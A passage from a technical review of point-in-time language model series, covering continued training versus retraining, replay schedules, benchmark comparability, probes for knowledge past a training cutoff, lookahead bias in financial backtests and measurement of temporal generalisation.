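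The retrained series does badly on pages from the current month mainly because its newest model is often out of date. In December 2016, for example, that model was from January 2015. The continued run had also trained on twice as many tokens by the end as the last retrained model. When Li and colleagues gave the continued run the same 220 billion tokens, its figures were 0.025, 0.055 and 0.171, all worse than those of the retrained series. Training from scratch on mixed text therefore produces the better model for the same number of tokens, but continued training takes less compute because each new model builds on the previous one.

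Li and colleagues chose settings such as the learning rate using only the first ten months of data. This rule is also sensible for a point-in-time series. If a builder tries several settings on the whole run and keeps the one that does best in 2024, later text slightly influences the earlier models.

### Replay

A model trained only on new text does very well on pages from the current month but becomes steadily worse on older ones (first row of the table). ChronoGPT may have the same problem. He et al. gave the ChronoGPT models the names of three successive American presidents and asked for the next. For the 2008 election, the models from 2010 to 2014 all named Barack Obama, and every model from 2015 to 2024 named George W. Bush. This looks like forgetting, but it is only one prompt, and web pages and news from 2015 and 2016 must have mentioned Obama constantly.

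Replay is the usual remedy. If $\alpha_t$ is the share of new text in month $t$ and $B$ is the monthly token budget, Li and colleagues usually take this many tokens from month $s$:

$$n_t(s)=\begin{cases}\alpha_t B & \text{if } s=t\\[4pt] \dfrac{(1-\alpha_t)\,B}{t-1} & \text{if } s<t\end{cases}$$

The two main settings for $\alpha_t$, the share of month $t$'s training tokens that come from that month's new text, were $1/2$ and $1/t$. In month 101 of the 440-billion-token run, $\alpha_t = 1/2$ gives 1.46 billion tokens of new text and about 15 million from each of the 100 earlier months. With $\alpha_t = 1/t$, every month gets the same 29 million, so new text makes up only 1% of that month's training.

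Equal shares worked best in TiC-CLIP, but that benchmark had about a tenth as many time steps. Over 114 months, equal shares leave the model too little new text, so the results in the fifth row of the table are poor on current pages. Half replay does slightly worse than equal shares on older pages but much better on current ones.

Methods that don't use old text helped less. One penalizes outputs that differ from those of the previous month's model, and it did not change the figures in the table. Another, elastic weight consolidation, slows changes to the parameters that matter most for older months. It reduced the loss on older pages from 0.082 to 0.055, about as much as the decaying learning rate did, but both made the model somewhat worse on current pages.

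Replay respects the cutoff, since all the replayed text is older than the current month, but it changes what a yearly checkpoint represents. With equal shares, a checkpoint resembles a model trained on a cumulative slice, while without replay it leans heavily towards the latest text. A builder who wants something like a five-year window could replay only the last five years, though older text would still have shaped the parameters early in the run. Replay also requires storing all the old text, and Li and colleagues leave that cost out of their comparison because they assume training costs far more.

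### Subjects that change fast and subjects that do not

The contrast between PyTorch and NumPy reported earlier extends to other subjects. The next table gives the same kind of figures for four specialised tests, with each model tested on text from about its own date. All the continued runs used 440 billion tokens and did not decay the monthly peak.

| Test text | New text only | Half replay | Equal shares | Retrained about every two years |
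|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch documentation | −0.002 | 0.032 | 0.119 | 0.057 |
| Stack Overflow answers (programming) | 0.045 | 0.065 | 0.087 | 0.056 |
| Stack Exchange answers (mathematics) | 0.030 | −0.008 | −0.025 | −0.028 |
| NumPy documentation | 0.070 | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.008 |

On PyTorch and Stack Overflow, every increase in replay made the model worse. Much of the replayed text is from before PyTorch existed, so it takes up training time without teaching the model anything about the library. Replay helped with mathematics, because the most useful crawls were those from before February 2016, and a model that trains only on new text gradually loses what it learned from them. Models trained without replay got better at NumPy until 2016 and then worse until 2024.

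Retraining from scratch was clearly best for NumPy and about as good as the best continued run for mathematics. No continued method matched it on every test, which Li and colleagues list as a limitation.

The Wikipedia tests suggest that not all forgetting is a loss of facts. On names in unchanged passages, the run with no replay and a decaying learning rate did slightly better on older months than the run with half replay and a constant peak learning rate (0.010 against 0.017, where lower is better). Models often did best on a given month's Wikipedia text years after training on that month's crawl. Later crawls still contain most old facts, so a model has many more chances to learn them. Part of what it forgets about old web pages may be their layout and style. Forgetting may therefore be less of a problem for studying facts with a continued series, but it still affects comparisons of loss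 on general web text.

### Which design to choose

Training every model from scratch on the same number of tokens gives a cleaner comparison of years. The training budget for each year and the amount of text in the earliest slice then limit the size of the models. Small models are acceptable because the comparison depends more on the models being equally good than on how good they are.

When the aim is the most capable model for each cutoff, for instance to backtest forecasts from news, continued training gives a better model for the same compute. A reasonable recipe is to replay earlier data for half of the training mix and run one learning-rate cycle per slice, with a peak rate that falls over the years. Fast-moving fields call for less replay and stable ones for more.

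Projects that need both comparability and size can copy TiC-LM's large first stage. Li and colleagues' model scored 48.5 on the 22 standard tests after training on 110 billion tokens from May 2013 alone. The runs that added 330 billion tokens from later months, for a total of 440 billion, finished between 48.8 and 50.1. Because general ability hardly changed, differences between checkpoints in such a series should be due more to date than they are in PIT or ChronoGPT. The drawback is that a quarter of all the training text comes from a single month.

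A builder could also train one shared model on text from before the earliest cutoff, then continue training a separate copy for each year on the same number of tokens. Every model would get the same amount of training, with less compute than training each one from scratch. None of the main series uses this design, though one of TiC-LM's experiments comes close. Li and colleagues continued training their May 2013 model on all the later months mixed together, and it scored 49.9, against 50.6 for the last model trained from scratch.

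Whichever shortcut a builder takes, it is worth also training two or three of the yearly models from scratch, with the same number of tokens as the matching checkpoints. If the 2015 and 2020 models differ by the same amount in both versions, the shortcut has probably not distorted the comparison. If they don't, the continued series is still usable for backtests, but the builder should not read differences between its checkpoints as changes over time.

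## Checking that the yearly models are comparable and know nothing past their cutoff

Even if a builder follows every step so far, one yearly model may be better overall than another, or a slice may contain text from after its cutoff. The finished models therefore need tests of general ability and of knowledge past the cutoff.

### Scores no better than guessing

Drinkall and colleagues ran their twelve models on five standard tests. HellaSwag and PIQA test everyday common sense. In Winogrande and the Winograd Schema Challenge (WSC), the model must identify the person or thing that a blank or pronoun stands for. TruthfulQA measures whether the model picks true answers over popular misconceptions. The models' average scores all lie between 48.4 and 49.0, which they take as evidence that the models differ mainly in the information in their training text.

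The table compares the yearly models with two others of about the same size, GPT-2 small and OPT-125m. Scores are percentages.

| Test | Questions | Guessing | Twelve yearly models | GPT-2 small | OPT-125m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 25 | 24.98–25.38 | 31.14 | 31.34 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 50 | 50.27–51.52 | 62.51 | 62.02 |
| Winogrande | about 1,300 | 50 | 49.64–51.62 | 51.62 | 50.20 |
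| TruthfulQA | 817 | see below | 52.25–53.30 | 40.69 | 42.87 |
| WSC | 104 | see below | 63.46 | 43.27 | 36.54 |
| Average | | | 48.43–48.99 | 45.85 | 44.60 |

The HellaSwag and PIQA scores are steady because they are at the level of guessing. On HellaSwag, guessing would score 25% with a standard error of 0.43 points, and all twelve models are within one standard error of that. On PIQA, guessing would score 50% with a standard error of 1.2 points, and the best model is 1.5 points above 50%. GPT-2 small does far better on both tests, so a model of this size can beat guessing. Drinkall and colleagues suggest that their training text was too factual and too uniform, which is plausible but hard to reconcile with their conclusion that the models perform in line with others of their size.

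The oddest result is on WSC, where all twelve models scored exactly 63.46%, as did the fourteen test models used to choose a 60:40 mix. Drinkall and colleagues attribute the identical scores to the small size of the test, but a small test would make scores vary more between models. They also give its size as 273 questions, and no whole number of correct answers out of 273 gives 63.46%. The score is 66 out of 104. The other WSC scores they report also fit 104 questions: GPT-2 small's 43.27% is 45 correct answers and OPT-125m's 36.54% is 38.

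A version with 104 questions exists. *Precise Task Formalization Matters in Winograd Schema Evaluations* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes how *SuperGLUE* (2019), a collection of language tests, turned the original puzzles into yes-or-no questions. For example, given the sentence "Jim yelled at Kevin because he was so upset", the model has to decide whether "he" is Jim. The set of 273 puzzles is balanced, so random guessing scores 50%, according to *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* (2018). The yes-or-no version is unbalanced, so a program that always gives the more common answer scores about 64% on the public leaderboard.

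Most likely, 66 of the 104 questions have one answer and 38 have the other, and every Time Machine GPT model gave the more common answer every time. OPT-125m and a third comparison model, GPT-Neo 125m, both scored 36.54%, or 38 out of 104, so they probably gave the less common answer every time. The 66:38 split is an inference from these scores, because the leaderboard figure is for a different set of questions, but the scores would be a remarkable coincidence otherwise.

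TruthfulQA is harder to interpret. Drinkall and colleagues list 22.5% as the score for guessing, which looks like the rate for the version where the model picks one answer. But they use a version that adds up the probability the model gives to all the true answers. Questions often have several true answers, so a model that could not tell true from false would probably score well above 22.5%. The yearly models may also beat GPT-2 small here because they have learned fewer misconceptions.

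The yearly models average higher than GPT-2 small only because of these two tests. Without WSC, they average between 44.7 and 45.4, and GPT-2 small averages 46.5.

Equal scores are evidence of equal ability only if the test could have revealed a difference, and a test that is too hard for every model cannot. In one of Drinkall's experiments, the model trained on 10 billion tokens did better on PIQA than the one trained on 2.5 billion (53.0% against 51.0%), yet its average score was 1.8 points lower. Nearly all of that drop came from WSC, where its score fell to 56.73%, presumably because it had stopped giving the same answer to every question, so the lower average may reflect an improvement.

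So these benchmarks could miss a noticeable difference in ability between the 2011 and 2022 models. For models this small, a builder would learn more by comparing their loss on text that appears in no slice and covers subjects whose language changes slowly, such as school mathematics or cooking. Loss can separate two weak models even when both score near chance on the benchmarks.

### Scores that rise with the year

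The DatedGPT models score well above chance on most of their tests. Yan and colleagues report seven-test averages of 39.4 for the 2013 model, 40.1 for 2017 and 41.8 for 2024, and describe the models as comparable. Part of this similarity again comes from chance-level scores, since every model gets between 23% and 26% on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge with four options per question.

In the full results for all twelve DatedGPT models, the HellaSwag score rises in every year but one, from 47.6% for the 2013 model to 53.2% for the 2024 model, with a standard error of about half a point. For comparison, the larger PIT model scores 7.9 points higher than the smaller one after training on about six times as many tokens. The DatedGPT models all had the same number of training steps, so the amount of training can't explain the rise.

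The web text may have become better training material. The largest yearly step, 1.6 points, is between the 2016 and 2017 models, which fits the widening of Common Crawl in 2017. The 2013 model also probably trained on the same text several times. Alternatively, the later models may have an advantage on HellaSwag, which dates from 2019. They trained on text closer to it in style, and crawls from 2019 on may contain some of its questions.

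An experiment by Luo and colleagues suggests that a benchmark's style can affect scores considerably. They removed the HellaSwag questions that need modern knowledge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite 2,048 of the rest in the style of the 1800s. For example, baking cookies might become baking biscuits at the hearth. The rewriting lowered the score of GPT-2 XL, a modern model, from 48.2% to 41.2% and raised that of their own model, which has a 1913 cutoff, from 36.2% to 40.0%. Style must have changed much less over the twelve years DatedGPT covers, but a benchmark written in 2019 still isn't equally suited to a 2013 model and a 2024 one.

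DatedGPT models from neighbouring years are close enough in ability for most purposes, but part of any difference between the 2013 and 2024 models probably reflects ability.

The PIT models are the strongest of the yearly series, and the 2024 version scores 72.2% on HellaSwag, but the later checkpoints have also had more training. Kelly and colleagues compared the average IFEval scores of the 2013–2020 and 2021–2024 checkpoints to see how well they follow checkable instructions. By the strictest measure, the later base models did slightly worse than the earlier ones (15.4% against 17.1%), but the later instruction-tuned models did better (23.1% against 20.1%). Models that look equal before tuning may therefore differ after it, so it is safest to compare them in the form in which they will be used.

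### New words and new leaders

To test the cutoff, Drinkall and colleagues measured how surprising their models found words and names that became common only after a certain date. They used perplexity with no surrounding text. If the model gives the $n$ tokens of a word the probabilities $q_1, \dots, q_n$, the perplexity of the word on its own is

$$(q_1 q_2 \cdots q_n)^{-1/n}$$

Drinkall and colleagues' printed formula divides the total loss by $n-1$ instead of $n$, presumably by mistake. They also describe each probability as independent of any preceding tokens. Taken literally, this would give a model no credit for learning that "VID" follows "CO". More likely, they left out only the text before the word and let the model use the word's own earlier tokens.

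Leaving out the context keeps the model from inferring the word from the surrounding sentence. Suppose a word has four tokens, and the model gives the first a probability of 1/10,000, because almost anything could come first. If the model has learned the word, it might give each later token a probability of 1/2, and the perplexity is about 17. If it hasn't, it might give each of them 1/100, and the perplexity is about 316.

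The first test measured perplexity on "COVID-19" and "coronavirus". The point-in-time models had very high perplexity on both words before the pandemic and very low perplexity afterwards. For comparison, Drinkall and colleagues made a temporally adapted model for each year by training the finished 2022 model on another billion tokens from that year's training set. In the years before the pandemic, when perplexity on these words should have been high, the adapted models had much lower perplexity than the point-in-time models.

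The extra training did not remove the knowledge because, although news from 2015 never mentions COVID-19, nothing in it contradicts the word's existence. The training adjusts the model to predict 2015 text, so it weakens what the model learned about 2020 only as a side effect.

The second test used the names of 310 national leaders from 154 countries who took office between 2013 and 2020, so that there were models for at least two years before and after each leader took office. Drinkall and colleagues averaged the perplexity of the names by the number of years before or after the leader took office. Two years before, the names already had much lower perplexity under the adapted models than under the point-in-time models. Adaptation had moved the adapted models only part of the way from the 2022 model towards the point-in-time models.

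The evidence of leakage is the gap between the two kinds of model. Recognising a leader early is not enough, because most future presidents are already ministers or party leaders. A small part of the gap could come from the adapted models' extra training (3.5 billion tokens in total, compared with 2.5 billion), which may make them slightly better at names in general.

Both tests are strong evidence against temporal adaptation but weaker evidence that the point-in-time models are free of leaks, since a few leaked names would hardly change an average over 310.

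### Effective cutoffs

In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) developed a more general probe for models whose training data is secret. They distinguish the *reported cutoff*, the date a developer announces, from the *effective cutoff*, which they define separately for each source. For example, a model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia is the date of the Wikipedia version it matches most closely.

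To find it, they took 5,000 of the most edited Wikipedia articles and downloaded a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured the model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of each version, dropped the highest and lowest 2.5% of values in each month and averaged the rest. If $P_m$ is the average for month $m$, the *relative perplexity* is

$$\tilde P_m=\frac{P_m-\min_k P_k}{\max_k P_k-\min_k P_k}$$

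which is 0 in the month that the model predicts best and 1 in the month it predicts worst. The month with a value of 0 is the effective cutoff, though the lowest point is often broad, and Cheng and colleagues advise treating it as a range.

The method works well where Cheng and colleagues could check it. Pythia, GPT-J and GPT-Neo all trained on a public corpus called the Pile, which includes a Wikipedia dump from March 2020, repeated three times. Their perplexity drops noticeably on versions of the test articles from that month. RedPajama's corpus includes a dump from March 2023, but the model trained on it has its lowest perplexity on versions from around the middle of 2019. When Cheng and colleagues searched the corpus for copies of the test articles, over 80% of those they found were versions from before 2023. Common Crawl had supplied many old versions, and deduplication had failed to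 remove them.

FalconRW's training data excluded Wikipedia's website, but the model had an effective cutoff of around January 2020 because other sites republish Wikipedia articles.

A lowest point after the cutoff on this probe would be a sign of leakage, and one long before it would mean that the model's knowledge is older than its label. Outdated knowledge is likely in series built only from Common Crawl, such as DatedGPT and PIT, because their slices hold many old copies of Wikipedia. Time Machine GPT should do better, since its Wikipedia text all comes from the end of the year. Running the probe on the twelve models would take little computing and would also test whether the reconstruction worked.

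Yan and colleagues applied a version of the probe to DatedGPT, using news headlines about listed companies from each quarter between 2013 and 2024. The relative perplexity of the 2020 model rises steadily from around 2020. They report the same pattern for all the cutoff years.

### Why the probe needs a control

Headlines from 2022 may be harder for any model than headlines from 2018, perhaps because they name more new companies or use more unusual words. Perplexity would then rise on the later headlines even for a model with no cutoff. Yan and colleagues don't plot a control model beside theirs, but the series provides a partial control. All twelve models were tested on the same headlines, so if the turning point moves from 2017 to 2020 as the cutoff does, the difficulty of the headlines can't explain the shift.

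The scaling also hides how much perplexity rises. Perplexities of 50, 50.2 and 51 become 0, 0.2 and 1, and so do perplexities of 50, 60 and 100. The curve shows when perplexity starts to rise but not whether the rise is large enough to matter. Dividing the 2020 model's perplexity by the 2024 model's for each quarter would solve both problems.

As a control, Luo and colleagues measured the models' surprise at short descriptions of 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. They used bits per byte, which allows a fair comparison between models with different tokenizers. The table gives the averages for events before and after each model's cutoff.

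| Model | Cutoff | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM (base) | 1913 | 1.235 | 1.604 | 1.30 |
| Talkie-1930 (base) | 1930 | 1.138 | 1.605 | 1.41 |
| GPT-1900 (base) | 1900 | 1.455 | 2.038 | 1.40 |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.650 | 1.960 | 1.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2023 | 0.855 | 1.214 | 1.42 |

Llama, the modern control, has the highest ratio, but this doesn't invalidate the test, because its "after" figure rests on only 38 events since 2023, which were new to it. The useful comparison is by decade. Over the twentieth century, the historical models' surprise rises while Llama's stays flat or falls slightly. Giving Llama's ratio for events before and after 1913 would have been clearer.

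The ratio also depends on how good the model is. TimeCapsuleLLM has the lowest ratio, probably because its surprisal is almost as high for events before 1875 as for later ones. A weak model can therefore look as if its training data included text from after the cutoff.

The most careful use of controls is by Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, who trained a model of 983 million parameters on Classical Chinese books that he selected as composed before 1840. The test text was a history compiled between 1914 and 1927, which narrates events year by year from 1645 to 1911, so a single work covers both sides of the cutoff. For a set of passages $S$, Liu divided the model's surprise per character, $h_M(S)$, by that of a modern reference model, $h_R(S)$, and then compared later events with earlier ones:

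$$\text{ratio}=\frac{h_M(S_{\text{after}})/h_R(S_{\text{after}})}{h_M(S_{\text{before}})/h_R(S_{\text{before}})}$$

The ratio was 1.38 for the historical model and between 0.99 and 1.01 for four modern ones. Liu then trained smaller models that differed only in their training text. Adding court records from 1821 onwards lowered the ratio from 1.33 to 1.16. The models with and without the records were within 2% of each other for every decade up to the 1810s and diverged in the 1820s. This is good evidence that the probe responds to what is in the corpus.

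An average over thousands of passages is not sensitive to small amounts of contamination. Liu searched the corpus for hand-picked markers and found later prefaces, modern editors' notes and at least four whole books that may date from after 1840. None of the probes of the finished model had revealed them.

### Asking about later events

A specific prompt can sometimes reveal knowledge from after the cutoff that doesn't show up in an average score. An earlier version of Liu's model, also meant to have a cutoff of 1840, was given a list of Chinese reign names ending with the one in use that year. The character it rated most likely to come next was the first character of the following reign name, which came into use in 1851. The corrected model ranked the same character 203rd.

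Luo and colleagues asked their models about 1,744 events and had Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite judge the answers. The best instruction-tuned version of TypewriterLM gave a fully correct answer for only 0.1% of the events after 1913, or about one in 1,168. But it did so for only 6.2% of the events before 1913, which its corpus should have covered. At that rate, one correct answer about a later event could mean that the training text covers about sixteen later events. This estimate is rough, because the corpus probably covers leaked events less thoroughly than older ones.

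The 2024 DatedGPT model makes up an answer when asked about Claude Code, a programming tool released in 2025, but a model of its size also makes up answers about many things that were in its training text. Failing to answer questions about later events is evidence that no later text got into the training data only if the model can answer comparable questions about earlier events.

When a model has learned about something that happened after its cutoff, that fact can help locate the error in its corpus. TypewriterLM had learned that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, and Luo and colleagues traced this to a yearly report on American mineral resources, whose later volumes were misdated to 1882, the date of the first. Builders of yearly series could keep a list of questions about events after each cutoff and search the corpus for the source whenever a model answers one correctly.

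### What later knowledge is worth in a forecast

If leakage hardly changed the results of a backtest, all this care would matter less to economists. Yan and colleagues tried to measure its effect with 61,290 headlines about individual companies from 2014 to 2024. They asked a model whether each headline was good, bad or neutral for the company's share price and scored the answer $s$ as +1, −1 or 0. They then estimated how well the score predicted the next day's return:

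$$R_{c,d+1}=a_c+m_d+b\,s_{c,d}+e_{c,d+1}$$

Here $R_{c,d+1}$ is the return on company $c$'s shares the day after a headline from day $d$, and $e$ is the part the equation leaves unexplained. The term $a_c$ absorbs each company's average return, and $m_d$ absorbs whatever moved the whole market that day. A model therefore gains nothing from information that a company did well over the whole period unless it also has some information about when.

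In the clean version of the test, the previous year's model rated each headline, so the 2013 model rated 2014 headlines. A one-standard-deviation rise in the score went with a next-day return 28.3 basis points higher (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point). When the 2024 model rated all the headlines, including those from years it had already trained on, the increase was 33.0 basis points. The Sharpe ratio, a trading strategy's average return divided by its volatility, rose from 3.20 to 3.65. By these measures, later knowledge inflated the result by about 15%.

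Yan and colleagues emphasise a larger number, a lookahead premium of 26.4 basis points with a t-statistic of 10.65 (the estimate divided by its standard error, where anything above 2 is conventionally significant). This comes from a different equation. If $u$ is the previous year's model's score and $v$ is the 2024 model's, they estimated

$$R=a_c+m_d+b_1 u+b_2\,(v-u)+e$$

The difference $v-u$ is zero whenever the two models agree, so $b_2$ measures how well the 2024 model's disagreements predict returns. The premium therefore doesn't measure how much a backtest would be overstated, which is closer to the 4.7 points between 28.3 and 33.0.

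The premium may not all come from lookahead either. Two people who rate the same headlines make different mistakes, so their combined ratings usually predict better than either person's alone, even if neither knows the future. A second model trained on exactly the same years would probably also have a positive $b_2$. The 2024 model may also be slightly more able, judging by its HellaSwag score. Yan and colleagues reply to the concern about quality that each of their models had the same amount of training, but that doesn't address the gain from combining two models' ratings.

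A test with the existing models could settle this. Neither the model from the year before the headline nor the one from two years before has information about the outcome. If the older model's disagreements with the year-before model also predicted returns, their premium would measure the benefit of a second opinion without lookahead. Any additional premium from the 2024 model's disagreements would then be better evidence of lookahead.

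Kelly and colleagues found no loss of this kind in a different test. They turned newswire articles into embeddings, averaged these by company and month, and built portfolios from them for January 2014 to May 2020. One version used the point-in-time model from the previous December, and the other used the final 2024 model throughout. The two performed about equally well. With instruction-tuned models, the point-in-time portfolio earned 11.3% a year (standard error 3.7) beyond what the 2024 portfolio could explain, while the 2024 portfolio earned 4.5% a year beyond what the point-in-time portfolio could explain.

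Kelly and colleagues suggest that training on later text changes a model's embeddings without making them more useful for predicting returns. Hindsight can affect the headline test more directly, because there the model gives an opinion about the company, while an embedding describes an article. Their evidence is also thin. It covers only 77 months, and a Sharpe ratio estimated from that many has a standard error of about 0.4, so a moderate effect of leakage in either direction could easily go unnoticed.

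## Measuring temporal generalisation

To measure how well a model trained on one year's text handles another year's, researchers fill in a grid with a row for each training year $s$ and a column for each test year $t$. The cell $L(s,t)$ is the average loss of the year-$s$ model on held-out text from year $t$. Twelve yearly models and twelve test sets make 144 cells, which take very little computation to fill compared with training the models.

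### From raw loss to excess loss

Here is an invented grid of raw losses for three models, trained on text from 2012, 2016 and 2020.

| Model | Text from 2012 | Text from 2016 | Text from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 3.30 | 3.18 | 3.13 |
| 2016 | 3.35 | 3.10 | 3.03 |
| 2020 | 3.42 | 3.15 | 2.95 |

All three models have their lowest loss on the 2020 text, which suggests that this text is easier to predict. The fall in the 2012 model's loss from 3.30 to 3.13 along the top row therefore probably doesn't mean that the model copes better with newer text.

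Comparisons within a column are fair, because all three models face the same text. Excess loss makes the columns comparable with one another by subtracting the loss of the model trained on the test year:

$$\Delta L(s,t) = L(s,t) - L(t,t)$$

| Model | Text from 2012 | Text from 2016 | Text from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| 2016 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 2020 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0 |

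The 2012 model gets steadily worse the further the text is from 2012. On text from 2020, its loss is 0.18 nats higher than the 2020 model's, so its perplexity is about 20% higher.

Real models' scores also change from one test year to the next for reasons unrelated to any cutoff. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on benchmarks with dated questions. Both versions did better on later years when answering questions about news from 2007 to 2020, but worse on later years when matching citations to papers. The news questions are all years older than the models, so the rise cannot come from the models going out of date.

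A single row is still enough to locate a cutoff, because perplexity starts to rise there. For models trained on the Pile, Cheng and colleagues found that perplexity on *New York Times* articles began to rise in early 2020, which is when the Pile's newest Common Crawl text dates from.

A large grid can be reduced to one curve by averaging all the cells with the same distance between training and test year. *Drift Happens* (2026) does this with the accuracy of image classifiers, because this is meant to separate the effect of distance from the difficulty of any single test period. The separation is incomplete if the averages use raw scores. In the invented grid, the average raw loss is 3.117 for models tested on their own year, 3.105 for text four years newer and 3.130 for text eight years newer. The models appear not to age because the average at the longest distance includes only the latest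 and easiest test year. Averaging the excess losses instead gives 0, 0.08 and 0.18. Averages at long distances also rest on little evidence, since a twelve-year grid has eleven cells that are one year ahead and only one that is eleven years ahead.

Excess loss is reliable only if the reference model is sound. If the 2016 training run had gone slightly wrong, raising the model's loss by 0.10 on all text, the 2012 and 2020 models would have excess losses of −0.02 and −0.05 on the 2016 text. This would wrongly suggest that they had learned more about 2016 than the model from that year. The 2016 model's excess losses would also rise, to 0.15 on the 2012 text and 0.18 on the 2020 text. Low values in a year's text column together with high values in its model row therefore point to a weak model, whereas an unusual year would affect only the column.

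### The 2021 measurement

The best-known study, *Mind the Gap* (Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2021), is older than all the yearly series. It compared two models of 287 million parameters each on the same 24,000 documents from 2018 and 2019, with 1,000 from each month. One model trained only on text up to September 2017. The control trained on the same amount of text, collected by working backwards from the end of 2019 and leaving out the test documents, so its training text overlapped the test period, as it does in an ordinary evaluation.

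They ran the comparison on the WMT news archive, on a much larger news collection called CustomNews, and on abstracts from arXiv.

| Collection | Share of the control's text from 2018–2019 | Perplexity of the control | Perplexity of the model trained on earlier text | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT news, from 2007 | 6.3% | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6.3% |
| CustomNews, from 1969 | 34.8% | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16.0% |
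| arXiv abstracts, from 1986 | 14.5% | 21.38 | 23.07 | 7.9% |

The gap is largest where the control had the most text from the test period, as Lazaridou and colleagues also point out. The last column does not measure the speed of change, because WMT and CustomNews are both news, and news did not change two and a half times as fast in one as in the other.

The older model also fell further behind the control in all three collections as the test months moved through 2018 and 2019. The researchers compared the two models month by month instead of following one model's perplexity over time, because months with longer documents have higher perplexity. To test longer time gaps, they trained eleven models on equal amounts of text, moving the training cutoff back six months each time until it reached September 2012. Models with earlier cutoffs had higher perplexity on the 2018–2019 documents. The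 researchers found the same pattern for earlier test years and for German news, where the perplexity gap was 15%.

Each model had its own tokenizer, so Lazaridou and colleagues summed the losses of the tokens in each word and calculated perplexity per word to keep the results comparable.

The older model fell behind fastest on proper names and numbers. It did badly on people whose position had changed during the test period, such as Bolsonaro and Pompeo, and on terms like "MeToo" whose public meaning had shifted. It also fell behind faster on politics and sport than on lifestyle.

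They also picked out 287 "emerging new words", which appeared at least 50 times in the test documents and either never appeared in the training text or appeared at most a fifth as often there. Examples are "Novichok" and "Ardern", the surname of New Zealand's then-new prime minister. The older model's perplexity on these words was 110, five times its overall perplexity.

But new words explain only a small part of the gap. They account for 87,636 of roughly 13 million words in the test documents, or about 0.7%. They would make up only half of the difference in loss between the two models even if the control had predicted every one perfectly, and less than a fifth if it had predicted them as well as an average word. Most of the gap must come from ordinary words that had each become slightly harder to predict, which fits Lazaridou and colleagues' observation that common nouns drive the overall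 trend.

Overall perplexity barely reflects improvements on new words, for the same reason. When the researchers continued training the older model on the test documents in date order, its perplexity on new words fell by 40%, from 110 to 66, while its overall perplexity fell by 1%.

An outdated model can also make up for some of its missing knowledge by using the text it is given. The older model's perplexity on new words was 695 at their first mention in a document, but 76 at the second if the first was still in its context. In a reading test where the accompanying article contained the answers to questions from 2009, a model trained on data through 2008 got the same score as one trained on data through 2009.

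Lazaridou and colleagues trained a larger model, with 448 million parameters, on the earlier text. Its perplexity was 5.5% lower than the smaller version's, but the two fell behind at rates that did not differ significantly. By late 2019, the small model trained on recent text did better than the large one trained on earlier text.

These results are dated. The models are tiny by current standards, and a 60% increase in size is too small to settle whether scale helps. Later experiments cover a wider range of sizes and more of the grid.

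### How ageing differs between kinds of text

In *No News is Good News*, Ngo, Araújo and colleagues (2021) tested the reverse, using training text newer than the test text. They trained three models of 128 million parameters, each on 10 gigabytes of Common Crawl from 2013, 2016 or 2020. They then tested the models on the One Billion Word Benchmark, a widely used collection of single sentences from 2011 news. The further a model's training year was from 2011, the higher its perplexity.

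Ngo and colleagues attribute this to the changing content of the web, and conclude that a benchmark made of old news penalises models for having newer knowledge. The conclusion is sensible, but they tested the three models on only one test set. The share of news in Common Crawl dropped steeply in 2017, so the 2020 model probably trained on less news than the other two. It could therefore have done worse on news sentences from any year. Testing the models on news from 2020 as well would have shown whether it did.

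Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, studied eight tasks on dated text from Twitter, scientific papers, news and restaurant reviews. They split each task's labelled data into periods with about the same number of examples, fine-tuned a copy of GPT-2 on each period, and tested every copy on fixed test sets from several periods. In a table with training periods as rows and test periods as columns, comparing the copies on one test set means comparing results within a column.

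They summarise each task with one number. If $S_{t'\to t}$ is the score of a model trained on period $t'$ and tested on period $t$, they calculate

$$D(t'\to t) = -\left(S_{t'\to t}-S_{t\to t}\right)\cdot \mathrm{sign}(t'-t)$$

The bracket is normally negative, because a model from the wrong period scores lower. The sign function makes $D$ negative for models older than the test text and positive for newer ones, so the plotted values for one test period fall roughly on a rising line instead of a V. The slope of that line, averaged over the test periods, is the temporal degradation score, which measures how many points a model loses per period of distance. It was 7.72 for guessing a politician's party from a tweet, 5.46 for guessing which of three outlets published an article, and 0.26 for predicting the star rating of a restaurant review.

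Using a single slope assumes that a model's score falls at the same rate whether the model is older or newer than the test text. Luu and colleagues' scores for the earliest and latest periods can be used to check this. The next table shows how many points a model loses in each case, compared with a model from the test period.

| Task | Periods | Points lost by the older model on newer text | Points lost by the newer model on older text |
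|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher of a news article | 2009–10 and 2015–16 | 35.8 | 22.8 |
| Party of a politician, from a tweet | 2015 and 2020 | 29.6 | 45.6 |
| Type of a scientific term | 1980–99 and 2010–16 | 15.3 | 7.6 |
| Conference of an AI paper | 2009–11 and 2018–20 | 13.0 | 7.0 |
| Framing of a news story | 2009–10 and 2015–16 | 7.4 | 3.2 |
| Type of a name in a tweet | 2014 and 2019 | 5.7 | 3.3 |
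| Summary of a news article | 2009–10 and 2015–16 | 2.8 | 8.6 |
| Rating of a restaurant review | 2013 and 2019 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

Performance fell more when moving forward in time in five tasks and when moving backward in three, although the difference for restaurant reviews is only 0.3 points. Summaries are scored on a different scale, so their row shows only which direction lowered performance more. In the party task, the balance of tweets changed as well as the language. Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015, and by 2020 the ratio had reversed. A classifier that had learned the old proportions would make errors for that reason alone. Luu and colleagues think that changes in language and changes in the task are hard to separate, and they do not try to separate them.

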